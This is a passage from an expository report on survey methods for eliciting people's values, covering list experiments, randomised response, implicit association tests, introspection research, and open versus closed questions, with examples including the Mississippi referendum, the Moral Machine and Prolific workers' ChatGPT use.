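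Other checks use statements that are false for almost everyone. In Singapore, a list experiment suggested that 12 per cent of respondents had been invited to dine with the prime minister. *Placebo statements in list experiments* (Riambau and Ostwald, 2020) found that the longer list inflated counts only among people with little education. It recommends adding an obviously false statement to the control list so that both lists have the same length. Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* reports better results from two online surveys, one of German students and one of Swiss adults. The surveys asked about three things that almost no respondent could have experienced, such as receiving a donated organ, and the list produced no significant false positives in five of six tests. Lists therefore don't always inflate estimates of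 rare traits. Education doesn't fully explain the difference between studies, because Kuhn and Vivyan's respondents were also relatively well educated.

### Coins

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses a random event to hide what each answer means. In one common version, an interviewer tells Ruth to toss a coin and keep the result private. She must say "yes" if it lands heads and answer honestly if it lands tails. A "yes" could then mean that she likes flattery or only that she got heads.

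If π is the true rate and λ is the share who say "yes", then half the respondents say "yes" because of the coin, and a fraction π of the other half say it because it is true:

λ = ½ + ½π, so π = 2λ − 1

If 70 per cent say "yes", for example, the estimated rate is 40 per cent.

A 2011 referendum in Mississippi allowed researchers to test this method and the list experiment against a real result. The proposal would have amended the state constitution to declare that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, only 44 per cent of likely voters planned to oppose it, but nearly 58 per cent voted no. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later surveyed 2,655 people who had voted in that election according to state records. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong for such Republican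 areas, with 65 per cent voting no overall.

When interviewers asked directly, 45 per cent of respondents said they had voted yes and 30 per cent said no, while most of the rest refused to answer or said they didn't know. Of those who answered yes or no, 40 per cent were opposed. With the coin, 68.5 per cent of those who answered said "yes". The formula gives 2 × 0.685 − 1 = 0.37, or 37 per cent in favour and 63 per cent opposed, two points from the official result. The simple list estimate was much further off, at 44 per cent opposed.

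Rosenfeld and colleagues also used statistical models to adjust for differences between counties and for nonresponse. After these adjustments, the average error was 24 points for the direct question, 15 for the list experiment and 4 for randomised response. They tried a fourth method, an endorsement experiment. Interviewers asked people to rate the governor and told half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. The researchers then used the effect of this information on his ratings to infer how people had voted. The error was 7 points, but the estimates were very noisy.

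The list itself may have been flawed. In the treatment group, 5 per cent counted all five items, although only 2 per cent of the control group counted all four ordinary ones. This result fails the test of the list experiment's assumptions, and no one knows why. The list also failed to protect respondents who answered "zero". The sensitive item was having voted yes, but the embarrassing vote was no, so their answer revealed it.

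Randomised response also had problems. In a practice round, interviewers told respondents to say "yes" if their coin landed heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said "yes", but about 8 per cent said "no". Among those who later revealed their practice toss, 65 per cent reported heads, which suggests that some never tossed a coin. In other studies, people who distrust the method have protected themselves by always saying "no". In Mississippi "no" was the embarrassing answer, so that habit would have moved the estimate closer to the truth by accident. Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for signs of this in the county results and found none. An alternative model that allowed for people who hadn't tossed still put opposition at 55 per cent, which is much closer to the truth than the direct question's estimate but not as close as 63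 per cent.

### Birthdays

The crosswise model needs no coin flip because it pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. Respondents report only whether their two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different. Researchers don't know when a given respondent's mother was born, but they know that about one mother in six has a birthday in those months.

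Let p be the share of people whose answer to the harmless question is yes, and let λ now be the share who report "same". People with the trait say "same" with probability p, and people without it do so with probability 1 − p. Solving for the true rate gives:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If nobody has the trait and p is one-sixth, then five-sixths of respondents should say "same", and the formula gives an estimate of zero. But if one respondent in ten answers at random, the share saying "same" falls from 83 to 80 per cent, and the estimate rises to 5 per cent.

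Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found errors of about this size among 1,685 members of a German online panel. They asked whether respondents had received a donated organ and whether they had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection that is extremely rare in Germany. Direct questions gave rates of practically zero for both, while the crosswise model gave 8 and 5 per cent. Random answers explained only part of the problem, and the share of "yes" answers to some of the harmless questions may also have differed from what the researchers assumed. Wolter and Diekmann later found false-positive rates of up to 15 per cent.

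The same German survey's estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points higher with the crosswise model than with a direct question. Some of the extra drinkers may be false positives, like the organ recipients, so the gap doesn't prove that the method made people more honest, as earlier researchers would have concluded. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) reviewed 141 items and found that the model's estimates averaged 4.9 points above direct ones. That is no more than the false-positive rate in Höglinger and Diekmann's survey, so the average difference could reflect little or no extra honesty.

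### Paid workers who use chatbots

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compares a direct question, a double list and records of behaviour as measures of AI use in online research. The survey covered 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. On 28 July 2026, about 500 of them were asked directly whether this statement was true: "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." The other 2,000 or so answered a double list that contained the same statement. The direct question gave a rate of 11.3 per cent and the list 14.2 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

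The researchers also had the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, who had donated them for an earlier study. They matched these histories to the workers' records of completed studies and used an AI model to judge which conversations had contributed to an answer. By this measure, 68.4 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study.

The 54-point gap between the list and the logs may overstate how many workers hide their AI use even on an anonymous list, because the two samples differ. Everybody in the second group used ChatGPT at least once a week, while a follow-up survey suggests that only about 63 per cent of the first group did. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, and nobody else ever used AI on a study, the true rate in the first group would be 0.634 × 0.684, or about 43 per cent. The difference between the samples would then account for 25 of the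 54 points, leaving 29 to explain. If some of the less frequent users had also used AI, more than 29 points would need explaining.

Forgetting could explain part of the remainder. The donors' records contained an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of them. The heaviest 5 per cent of users made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The other workers averaged about seven assisted submissions each, in records that spanned more than three years, and many of these involved a single exchange with the chatbot. A worker could easily forget such limited use when answering a survey.

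The wording may also have mattered. The researchers counted any submission where ChatGPT materially contributed to an answer, whether or not the study allowed it, but a worker who had asked it for one fact might not think of this as using AI "to help complete" a study. The logs may also overstate how many workers ever had help. The AI model agreed with a human judge on 88 of 100 submissions, and one wrong judgement among a worker's dozens of ChatGPT conversations would be enough to count that worker as a user.

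A list experiment protects only people who know the embarrassing answer and want to hide it, so it can't correct for forgetting or for a different reading of the question. The small gap between the list and direct estimates therefore suggests little deliberate concealment, unless the workers also distrusted the list. Some might have, because the platform that pays them was also hosting the survey and they may have feared losing work. However, researchers had paid for all 60 of the reviewed submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions.

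In 55 per cent of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT had supplied material for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference. This matters for research on values, but it is unlikely to distort most surveys much because only 1 per cent of submissions were affected. A survey that attracts the heaviest users could be an exception.

### What indirect questions cannot reach

Like a promise of anonymity, these methods hide Ruth's answer from the interviewer, but they can't reveal a preference she doesn't know she has. If she sincerely believes that she wants hard truths from a chatbot, she will leave the statement about flattery out of her count, and using a coin or a birthday to disguise her answer wouldn't help either. The near-zero results for prejudice are therefore compatible with a good deal of prejudice that people deny to themselves.

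Researchers also have to think of a sensitive item before they can put it on a list. In Mississippi, they knew where to look because a poll had missed the official result by almost 14 points. People don't vote on whether they like flattery, so no official result would reveal that a survey had missed it. If the survey's designers don't suspect that users like flattery, they will leave it out of both the direct questions and the lists, and the two sets of results may agree perfectly despite the omission.

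## Implicit measures and the limits of self-knowledge

Lists and coin tosses can't help if Ruth is wrong about what she wants. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that people make honest mistakes about their own reasons and attitudes. Since the 1990s, many have tried to get around the problem by timing people's reactions instead of asking for their opinions.

### Honest mistakes about reasons

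In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

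Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes what, not by observing their own minds. In another of their studies, 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports may have been similar guesses.

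The researchers admit they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may also have known that position affected them but denied it to avoid looking silly.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found people much better informed about their reasons. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between the two averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The team also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was 0.44. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices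 and earned money for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. Participants therefore seem to have known something their choices alone did not reveal.

These results are compatible with the stockings study. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would report the cause of a choice accurately when it was noticeable and plausible. Morris and colleagues told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were sensible reasons displayed on a screen. Ruth can probably say how much she values detail over brevity in a set of comments. She is less likely to notice the influence of something she doesn't regard as a reason, such as a compliment in the first line.

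### Defending the opposite view

Mistakes about reasons would matter less if people could recognise their own opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick clipboard to test whether they can. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

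When participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper with some of the statements on it stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. A statement that surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now read "permitted", next to the participant's unchanged rating. The researchers then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which were now answers to reversed statements.

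Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed, according to three raters who didn't know the original answers. Participants noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed almost a third where they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

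Choice blindness is the failure to notice a mismatch between what one chose and what one received. In the first experiment on it, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph. They missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

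Some people in the park may have noticed a reversal but felt too awkward to mention it. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by promising not to judge anyone's opinions, and afterwards asked a series of increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed wrong. Many participants may instead have had non-attitudes, meaning they had no real view to reverse. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that about half of Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues in their news.

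Whichever explanation is right, asking people to justify a rating is a poor way to confirm it, since many can justify the opposite just as well. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that a firm gut feeling lies beneath an unreliable answer. As Hall and colleagues point out, participants with such a feeling should have sensed that the reversed statement was wrong.

### How the Implicit Association Test works

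The best-known attempt to measure gut feelings is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. It assumes that people sort things faster when items they associate with each other share a key. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, describe a version about the candidates in the 2000 American presidential election. Words and pictures appear one at a time, and the participant sorts each as quickly as possible by pressing a left or right key. The test has seven blocks:

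| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Bush | Gore |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 4 | 40 | Pleasant words and Bush | Unpleasant words and Gore |
| 5 | 20 | Gore | Bush |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |
| 7 | 40 | Pleasant words and Gore | Unpleasant words and Bush |

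In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn the keys. The score compares blocks 3 and 4 with blocks 6 and 7. Someone who prefers Bush should respond faster when Bush and pleasant words share a key. Half of the participants start with the blocks that pair Gore with pleasant words, because the order affects the results.

Before calculating the score, the researchers discard any response that took longer than ten seconds. They also exclude people who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 0.3 seconds, since these people were probably pressing keys without looking. Mistakes add time, either because the participant has to correct them before continuing or because the researchers add a penalty. The score, D, is then:

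D = ½ × [(M6 − M3) / S36 + (M7 − M4) / S47]

Here M3 is the person's average response time in block 3, and so on. S36 is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the person's times across blocks 3 and 6, and S47 is the same for blocks 4 and 7. If someone averages 700 milliseconds with the Bush pairing and 850 with the Gore pairing, and both standard deviations are 300, D is 150 / 300, or 0.5 in Bush's favour. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because slow responders tend to have larger gaps between the two pairings, whatever their attitudes.

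A version of the test for Ruth could replace the candidates with flattering and critical comments on a manuscript. If she were faster when flattery shared a key with pleasant words, her score would favour flattery. But the score only compares the two kinds of comment, so it could be the same whether she loves flattery or merely hates criticism.

### From a score to a hidden attitude

Suppose Ruth gets a high score but says that she dislikes flattery. A researcher who concludes that she unknowingly likes it has to assume that the test measures an attitude, that this attitude is distinct from the one she reports, and that she is unaware of it. The attitude must also predict her behaviour to be of much use to a chatbot designer.

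There is good evidence that scores are related to attitudes. In data from a public website, scores on the Bush–Gore test correlated at 0.78 with visitors' stated opinions of the candidates. The correlation was 0.36 for a test about black and white people and 0.17 for one about young and old people. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that 73 per cent of white visitors to the same research project's website, but only 41 per cent of black visitors, had scores favouring white people.

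That 41 per cent may reflect a preference for white people that many black visitors have absorbed, or it may partly reflect associations that are common in the surrounding culture, whether or not a person shares them. A test about flattery would have the same problem, because almost everybody has learned to associate compliments with pleasant things, whether or not they want compliments from a chatbot.

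Individual scores also change a lot between sittings. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (Schimmack, 2021) cites a study in which more than 3,000 medical students took the race test three times over six years. The correlations between sittings were about 0.4, so scores at one sitting explained only about 16 per cent of the variation in scores at another. Students' own ratings of their warmth towards each group were somewhat more stable, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.52.

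Schimmack thinks the test measures a stable attitude with a lot of error, because the correlation was no lower over the full six years than over shorter gaps. In *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue that much of the change is real, because people react differently in different contexts. They cite research in which scores became more stable when the test included the same relevant background each time. On either view, a single score is weak evidence about Ruth's lasting tastes.

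### One attitude or two

IAT scores have low correlations with self-reports. Researchers once took this as a sign that people hold two separate attitudes, one implicit and one explicit, but random error in either measure or lying on the questionnaire would also lower the correlation.

If implicit attitudes were separate from explicit ones, different implicit tests should agree with each other better than they agree with self-reports. Schimmack gives figures for the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and evaluative priming, which measures how a briefly shown picture affects how quickly people judge the word that follows. On race, the IAT correlated 0.24 with priming and 0.31 with self-ratings. On political orientation, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.63.

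In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski cite an analysis of 24,015 people in which a model with two kinds of attitude fitted the data better than a model with one. Schimmack disputes that team's modelling and finds that implicit and explicit measures capture mostly the same thing. The dispute over the models continues, but the defenders have largely given up the claim that the attitudes are separate. Gawronski and colleagues "fully agree" that there is no evidence for it. They treat an IAT score as a quick, unintended response, whereas a questionnaire gives people time to think about what they want to say.

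### Predicting one's own score

Asking people to predict their IAT scores is a simple way to find out whether they are unaware of what the test measures. Adam Hahn and colleagues did this in 2014 with five tests: three comparing ethnic minorities with white people, one comparing celebrities with ordinary people, and one comparing children with adults. According to *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024), the correlation between the typical participant's five predictions and five scores was 0.65.

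Participants might have predicted their scores by knowing which groups most people favour. In *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022) tested this by asking 86 people to predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes, such as associating men with mathematics and women with language. People's predictions correlated with their scores at 0.63 and matched those scores better than the predictions of randomly chosen other participants did, so shared knowledge explained only part of their success.

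Goedderz and Hahn tested a subject on which people's reactions follow less of a common pattern. They asked 105 people in Cologne to predict how they would react to croissants, cake and other baked goods compared with plain bread. Their predictions were about as accurate as those 359 earlier participants had made about their reactions to social groups. The main difference was that people tended to call a preference "mild" when it concerned social groups, but would call the same level of preference "moderate" or "strong" when it concerned food. This looks more like reluctance to use an unflattering label than ignorance of the reaction.

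The experiments don't show that participants had always known about their reactions. The researchers first explained what spontaneous reactions are and showed people the pictures from the tests, so some may have noticed a reaction for the first time. Ruth might similarly be unaware of her taste for praise until somebody asks her to imagine opening a flattering message and a critical one. But that question would be enough to reveal it, and nobody would need to time her responses.

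Rahmani Azad and colleagues also found that people can report a belief and a reaction separately. Stated beliefs about men and women predicted the pattern of a person's scores fairly well on their own, but added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for the person's predictions. When the results of an ordinary questionnaire and an IAT differ, the questionnaire may have measured the belief rather than the reaction.

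### Predicting behaviour

In reviews of past research, the average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour ranges from 0.14 to 0.28. Brownstein and colleagues point out that correlations of this size are normal in psychology. American college entrance exams, for example, have a correlation of 0.24 with first-year grades. But this comparison does not show whether an implicit measure adds anything to a questionnaire, which is cheaper to run.

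Supporters and critics of implicit measures jointly designed a study of that question, an approach called adversarial collaboration. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) gave 2,114 white Americans four indirect tests, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks in which they could discriminate, for instance by entrusting less money to a partner. Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about 2.5 per cent beyond that.

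Both percentages come from models that correct for measurement error and estimate a general tendency to discriminate. Predictions of what a person will do in any one task are much worse. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence*, a critical blog post, lists the race IAT's correlations with the four tasks as 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11. Even the highest accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in that task.

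In *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, Feraco (2025) doubts even the 2.5 per cent. If a single attitude causes both the test scores and the self-reports, each will seem to predict something the other doesn't, because each captures a bit of the attitude that the other misses. Feraco showed this with simulated data in which neither measure had any effect of its own. When he then added a general attitude to Axt and colleagues' model, the separate effect of the indirect tests was no longer statistically significant.

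The general warning is sound, but the new result is weak evidence. Feraco's published code estimates eight quantities from the six variances and covariances among three factors, so many different answers fit the data equally well. The extra 2.5 per cent may come from a distinct kind of reaction or just from a second imperfect measurement of the same attitude.

Implicit measures could still predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. Brownstein and colleagues cite a review of 167 studies of priming tests, where the average correlation with behaviour was 0.28. It rose to about 0.4 where theories predict a strong link, such as when people have little chance or desire to think before acting, and fell to about zero where theories predict none. Axt and colleagues found some support for this, since the indirect tests predicted more among people with weaker mental control or less motivation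 to avoid prejudice. An annotator comparing chatbot answers in a hurry might be in a similar position, though these studies didn't test that.

### The case for asking

In *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue that researchers should usually just ask people. They attribute the popularity of implicit measures partly to mistaken beliefs about the drawbacks of self-reports. Gawronski also co-wrote the two defences of implicit measures discussed above, but he defends the tests as a way to study quick reactions, not as the best way to learn what somebody thinks.

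In a published comment, Moreau objected that instability is a fault only in a test of something stable, since a measure of a passing state should change. Corneille and Gawronski (2025), in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, agree, but note that researchers often use implicit measures to predict later behaviour, which requires stability. Moreau also suggested that self-reports may be too coarse to detect small changes between situations. Corneille and Gawronski reply that many questionnaires already measure momentary states, and that they know of no evidence that implicit measures measure them better.

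Moreau's other two objections bear more directly on hidden values. He thinks comparing predictive power is unfair because implicit measures are meant to capture broad attitudes that people cannot consciously access. Corneille and Gawronski reply that the evidence suggests the tests do not capture anything unconscious. The prediction studies support them, at least when people are prompted to pay attention to their reactions.

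Finally, Moreau proposed using both kinds of measure to find where a person's lasting attitudes and momentary reactions diverge. Corneille and Gawronski would rather compare two questionnaires, one about how people feel in general and one about how they feel now. A sorting task differs from a rating scale in so many ways that a gap between them is hard to interpret. If Ruth's IAT score and her questionnaire disagreed, the cause might be self-deception, but it might also be the choice of words, the time pressure, or the IAT's comparison of two things where the questionnaire rates only one.

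### What an inventory of values could gain

An organisation compiling a list of what people value could make some use of implicit measures. Averaging over many people removes much of the random error, so the tests are better for tracking groups than for judging individuals. Ratliff and Smith report that the preference for straight over gay people on the IAT fell by 65 per cent between 2007 and 2020, although visitors to the test website are not a representative sample. A sharp difference between a group's scores and its survey answers would also give interviewers a reason to ask more about that subject.

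The tests are much less suited to producing the list itself. Values can serve as categories, and *Assessing the validity of the Self versus other interest implicit association test* examines a version that contrasts self-interest with interest in others. But researchers have to choose the categories in advance, as they do the items in a list experiment. Comparing every pair of 30 values would also take 435 tests, or about 36 hours per person at five minutes each. Using one common baseline, as the Cologne study did with bread, would reduce the number to 30, but each score would then also depend on people's feelings about the baseline.

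It would be easier to ask Ruth how she expects to feel when a chatbot praises her chapter, and whether she wants the praise. The IAT addresses only the first question. She may feel a rush of pleasure at the praise and still want the chatbot to tell her that chapter three drags.

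## Values that surface only when someone asks

Ordinary surveys, like list experiments and implicit measures, can miss any value their designers don't think to ask about. To see how much the choice of options matters, survey researchers have given one random group a list of possible answers and let another answer in their own words.

### The same question with and without a list

In an experiment described in their 1981 book, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people in the United States to name the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When given a list of answers that included "To think for themselves", 61.5 per cent chose it. Without a list, only 4.6 per cent volunteered an answer that fitted that description.

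A school board that saw only the open answers would conclude that hardly anyone puts independent thinking first, while the closed answers would suggest that most people do. The percentages alone don't show which conclusion is right. The list may have reminded some people of a value they hold deeply, and others may have chosen independent thinking because it sounded admirable, though they had never thought much about it. Some of those who answered "a good education" without a list may also have meant something close to independent thinking.

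Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give more detail on another of these experiments, which asked what people would most prefer in a job:

| Answer | Chosen from the list | Volunteered without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
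| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | not offered | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | not offered | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | not offered | 14.9% |

When people answered in their own words, nearly 60 per cent of the answers fell outside the five listed options, yet only 1 per cent of the people who saw the list gave an answer that wasn't on it. Men seemed to value pay and advancement more than women did when both chose from the list, but the difference disappeared in the open answers.

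A poor list of options was the obvious explanation, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one based on what people had volunteered and ran the experiment twice more. Even the new options covered only 58 per cent of the open answers, and the two formats still gave different results for the options they shared. However, Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that answers to a well-made closed question are sometimes more valid than open answers.

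Adding an "other" option generally fails to draw out answers missing from a survey's list, because people tend to restrict themselves to the options in front of them (Krosnick and Presser, *Question and Questionnaire Design*, 2009). In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this with a deliberately bad list of the country's most important problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Respondents could name a different problem if they preferred, but 60 per cent picked one of the four. In a group that answered without a list, about 2 per cent named any of them.

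Omitting options can even change how the remaining ones rank. Krosnick and Presser conclude that a closed question of this type often works only if its options are comprehensive, and that finding those options may first require a large trial of the open version. By then, they point out, it may be more practical to ask the open question.

### A questionnaire from Hong Kong

A missing option distorts one question, but a questionnaire can also omit a whole subject. In the 1970s the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries and found four dimensions on which national cultures differed, such as individualism versus collectivism. Other surveys gave similar results, but Western researchers had designed them too, so the agreement might only have reflected what they thought to ask.

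Michael Bond, a Canadian psychologist in Hong Kong, tested this with a different list of values. According to Knowledge Jump's *Long-Term vs Short-Term Orientation*, he asked Chinese social scientists to name at least ten values basic to Chinese people. The resulting Chinese Value Survey included items that many Westerners found strange, such as filial piety, which covers obeying, respecting and financially supporting one's parents. Bond's colleagues gave the survey to students in more than 20 countries, and the team published the results in 1987.

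The answers again produced four dimensions. Three correlated strongly with three of Hofstede's, although the questions were quite different, which suggests that those three were more than a product of Western questionnaires. The fourth, which Bond called Confucian work dynamism, was unrelated to any of Hofstede's dimensions. Countries at one end placed more weight on persistence and thrift, and countries at the other on respect for tradition and "saving face". The dimension correlated at 0.70 with countries' economic growth between 1965 and 1984, and Hofstede considered this important enough to add a fifth dimension to his model.

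The link with growth is tentative because it rests on about 20 countries, and a few fast-growing East Asian economies could account for much of it. More important here, thousands of Hofstede's respondents could have had strong feelings about thrift without his analysis revealing it.

Bond's list, in turn, produced no match for Hofstede's dimension of uncertainty avoidance, which concerns how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. Neither list was neutral, and each led to a dimension that the other had missed. Hofstede and a colleague later found a dimension very similar to Bond's in the World Values Survey, using ten questions chosen because they seemed relevant. Questions from a largely Western survey could therefore measure it once researchers knew what to look for.

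### Harmless offences

Moral psychologists had a similar gap. Many of them defined morality in terms of harm, rights and justice, so they interviewed people about acts such as hitting and stealing. People who also condemned acts that hurt nobody had little chance to say so.

In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published interviews with 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Brazil and the United States. They told each person short stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and uses it to clean her toilet. In another, a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone and whether the person who did it should be stopped or punished. They also asked whether seeing it would bother the interviewee, and whether it would be acceptable in a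 country where it was customary.

Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other people, especially in Brazil, considered them morally wrong. Among those who did, being bothered by an act predicted their judgement better than thinking it had hurt someone. Psychologists often study university students because they are easy to recruit, so their usual participants were the people least likely to reveal the moral values that standard questions missed.

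One objection is that the interviewees may not have believed that the acts were harmless. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that people see victims even where a story says there are none. Someone who condemns eating the dog might worry about disease, or about what the children will learn. If he is right, the interviews uncovered a broader idea of harm rather than a separate kind of moral value. Either way, many people condemned acts that a standard interview would never have covered.

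### Letting the car treat people equally

Gray also helped to find a missing option in one of the largest studies of moral preferences. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than two million people. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people preferred to save the young over the old and, less strongly, women over men. Visitors had to choose one group or the other and couldn't say that the car should ignore age or sex.

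Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 2,352 people in Britain and the United States to one of two versions of a question about whom a self-driving car should save. The first version offered two choices, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The second added the option of treating both groups equally. In the first version, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. In the second, 97.9 per cent wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

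These answers are consistent. With only two options, a slight leaning counts as much as a firm conviction. A woman who thinks a car should ignore people's sex, but would save a woman over a man if she had to choose, gives the same answer as someone who thinks men's lives are worth less. The forced choice measures which way people lean, and policymakers could easily mistake that for what people want.

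In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues objected that the new option, equal treatment, had an unfair advantage because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. A description such as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate and much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore social status.

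Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The midpoint, which meant treating both groups equally, was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people favoured saving the young. By contrast, about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen to treat children and elderly people equally. The website set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced its final position, although more than 99 per cent of these visitors moved at least one slider.

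The added option therefore revealed a preference about sex and status that held when the wording and format changed. The result on age depends heavily on how researchers ask, and Awad and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may not be settled yet.

Visitors' slider settings clearly differed from their earlier choices on only one feature, social status. They had favoured people of high status in their choices, but they set the slider to equality. The researchers suspect that the choices reflected a bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

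### Why nobody asks

Some values seem too obvious to mention. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Most people would be horrified by that future, but few would think to list "variety" among their values, because nothing in ordinary life threatens to remove it completely. The omission becomes dangerous only if a powerful system pursues the listed values and nothing else. This thought experiment is not evidence about what people write on surveys, but it suggests a practical way to test for an obvious value, by describing a world without it and seeing whether people object.

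Other values are hard to ask about because there is no word for them. In the 1960s the anthropologist Robert Levy noticed that Tahitians who had suffered a loss often said they felt tired, heavy or ill. They had few words for sadness and tended not to connect the feeling with the loss. Levy called this hypocognition, meaning a culture's having few concepts for some part of experience. A questionnaire about grief would have picked up little of this in Tahiti, though people were evidently suffering.

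The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a related problem in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor had repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for her reason for leaving, so she cited personal reasons, and officials rejected her claim. Women who met to discuss her case and their own experiences then came up with the term "sexual harassment". Fricker calls such a gap a hermeneutical injustice when it exists because a group has had too little say in shaping shared concepts, whereas hypocognition needn't involve any such unfairness.

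A survey of office workers in 1970 would not have listed sexual harassment as an option, and many workers might have answered an open question with something like "personal reasons". But Wood knew something was wrong and could have described what the professor did. Stories like those of Haidt and his colleagues can therefore elicit values that labels can't, because people can condemn an act without having a name for what is wrong with it.

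A question may also go unasked because the people who set the agenda have no interest in it. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who studied power by looking at who won disputes. They pointed out that power also includes keeping an issue from becoming a dispute. In one of their examples, a professor decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence, so the minutes would record no disagreement.

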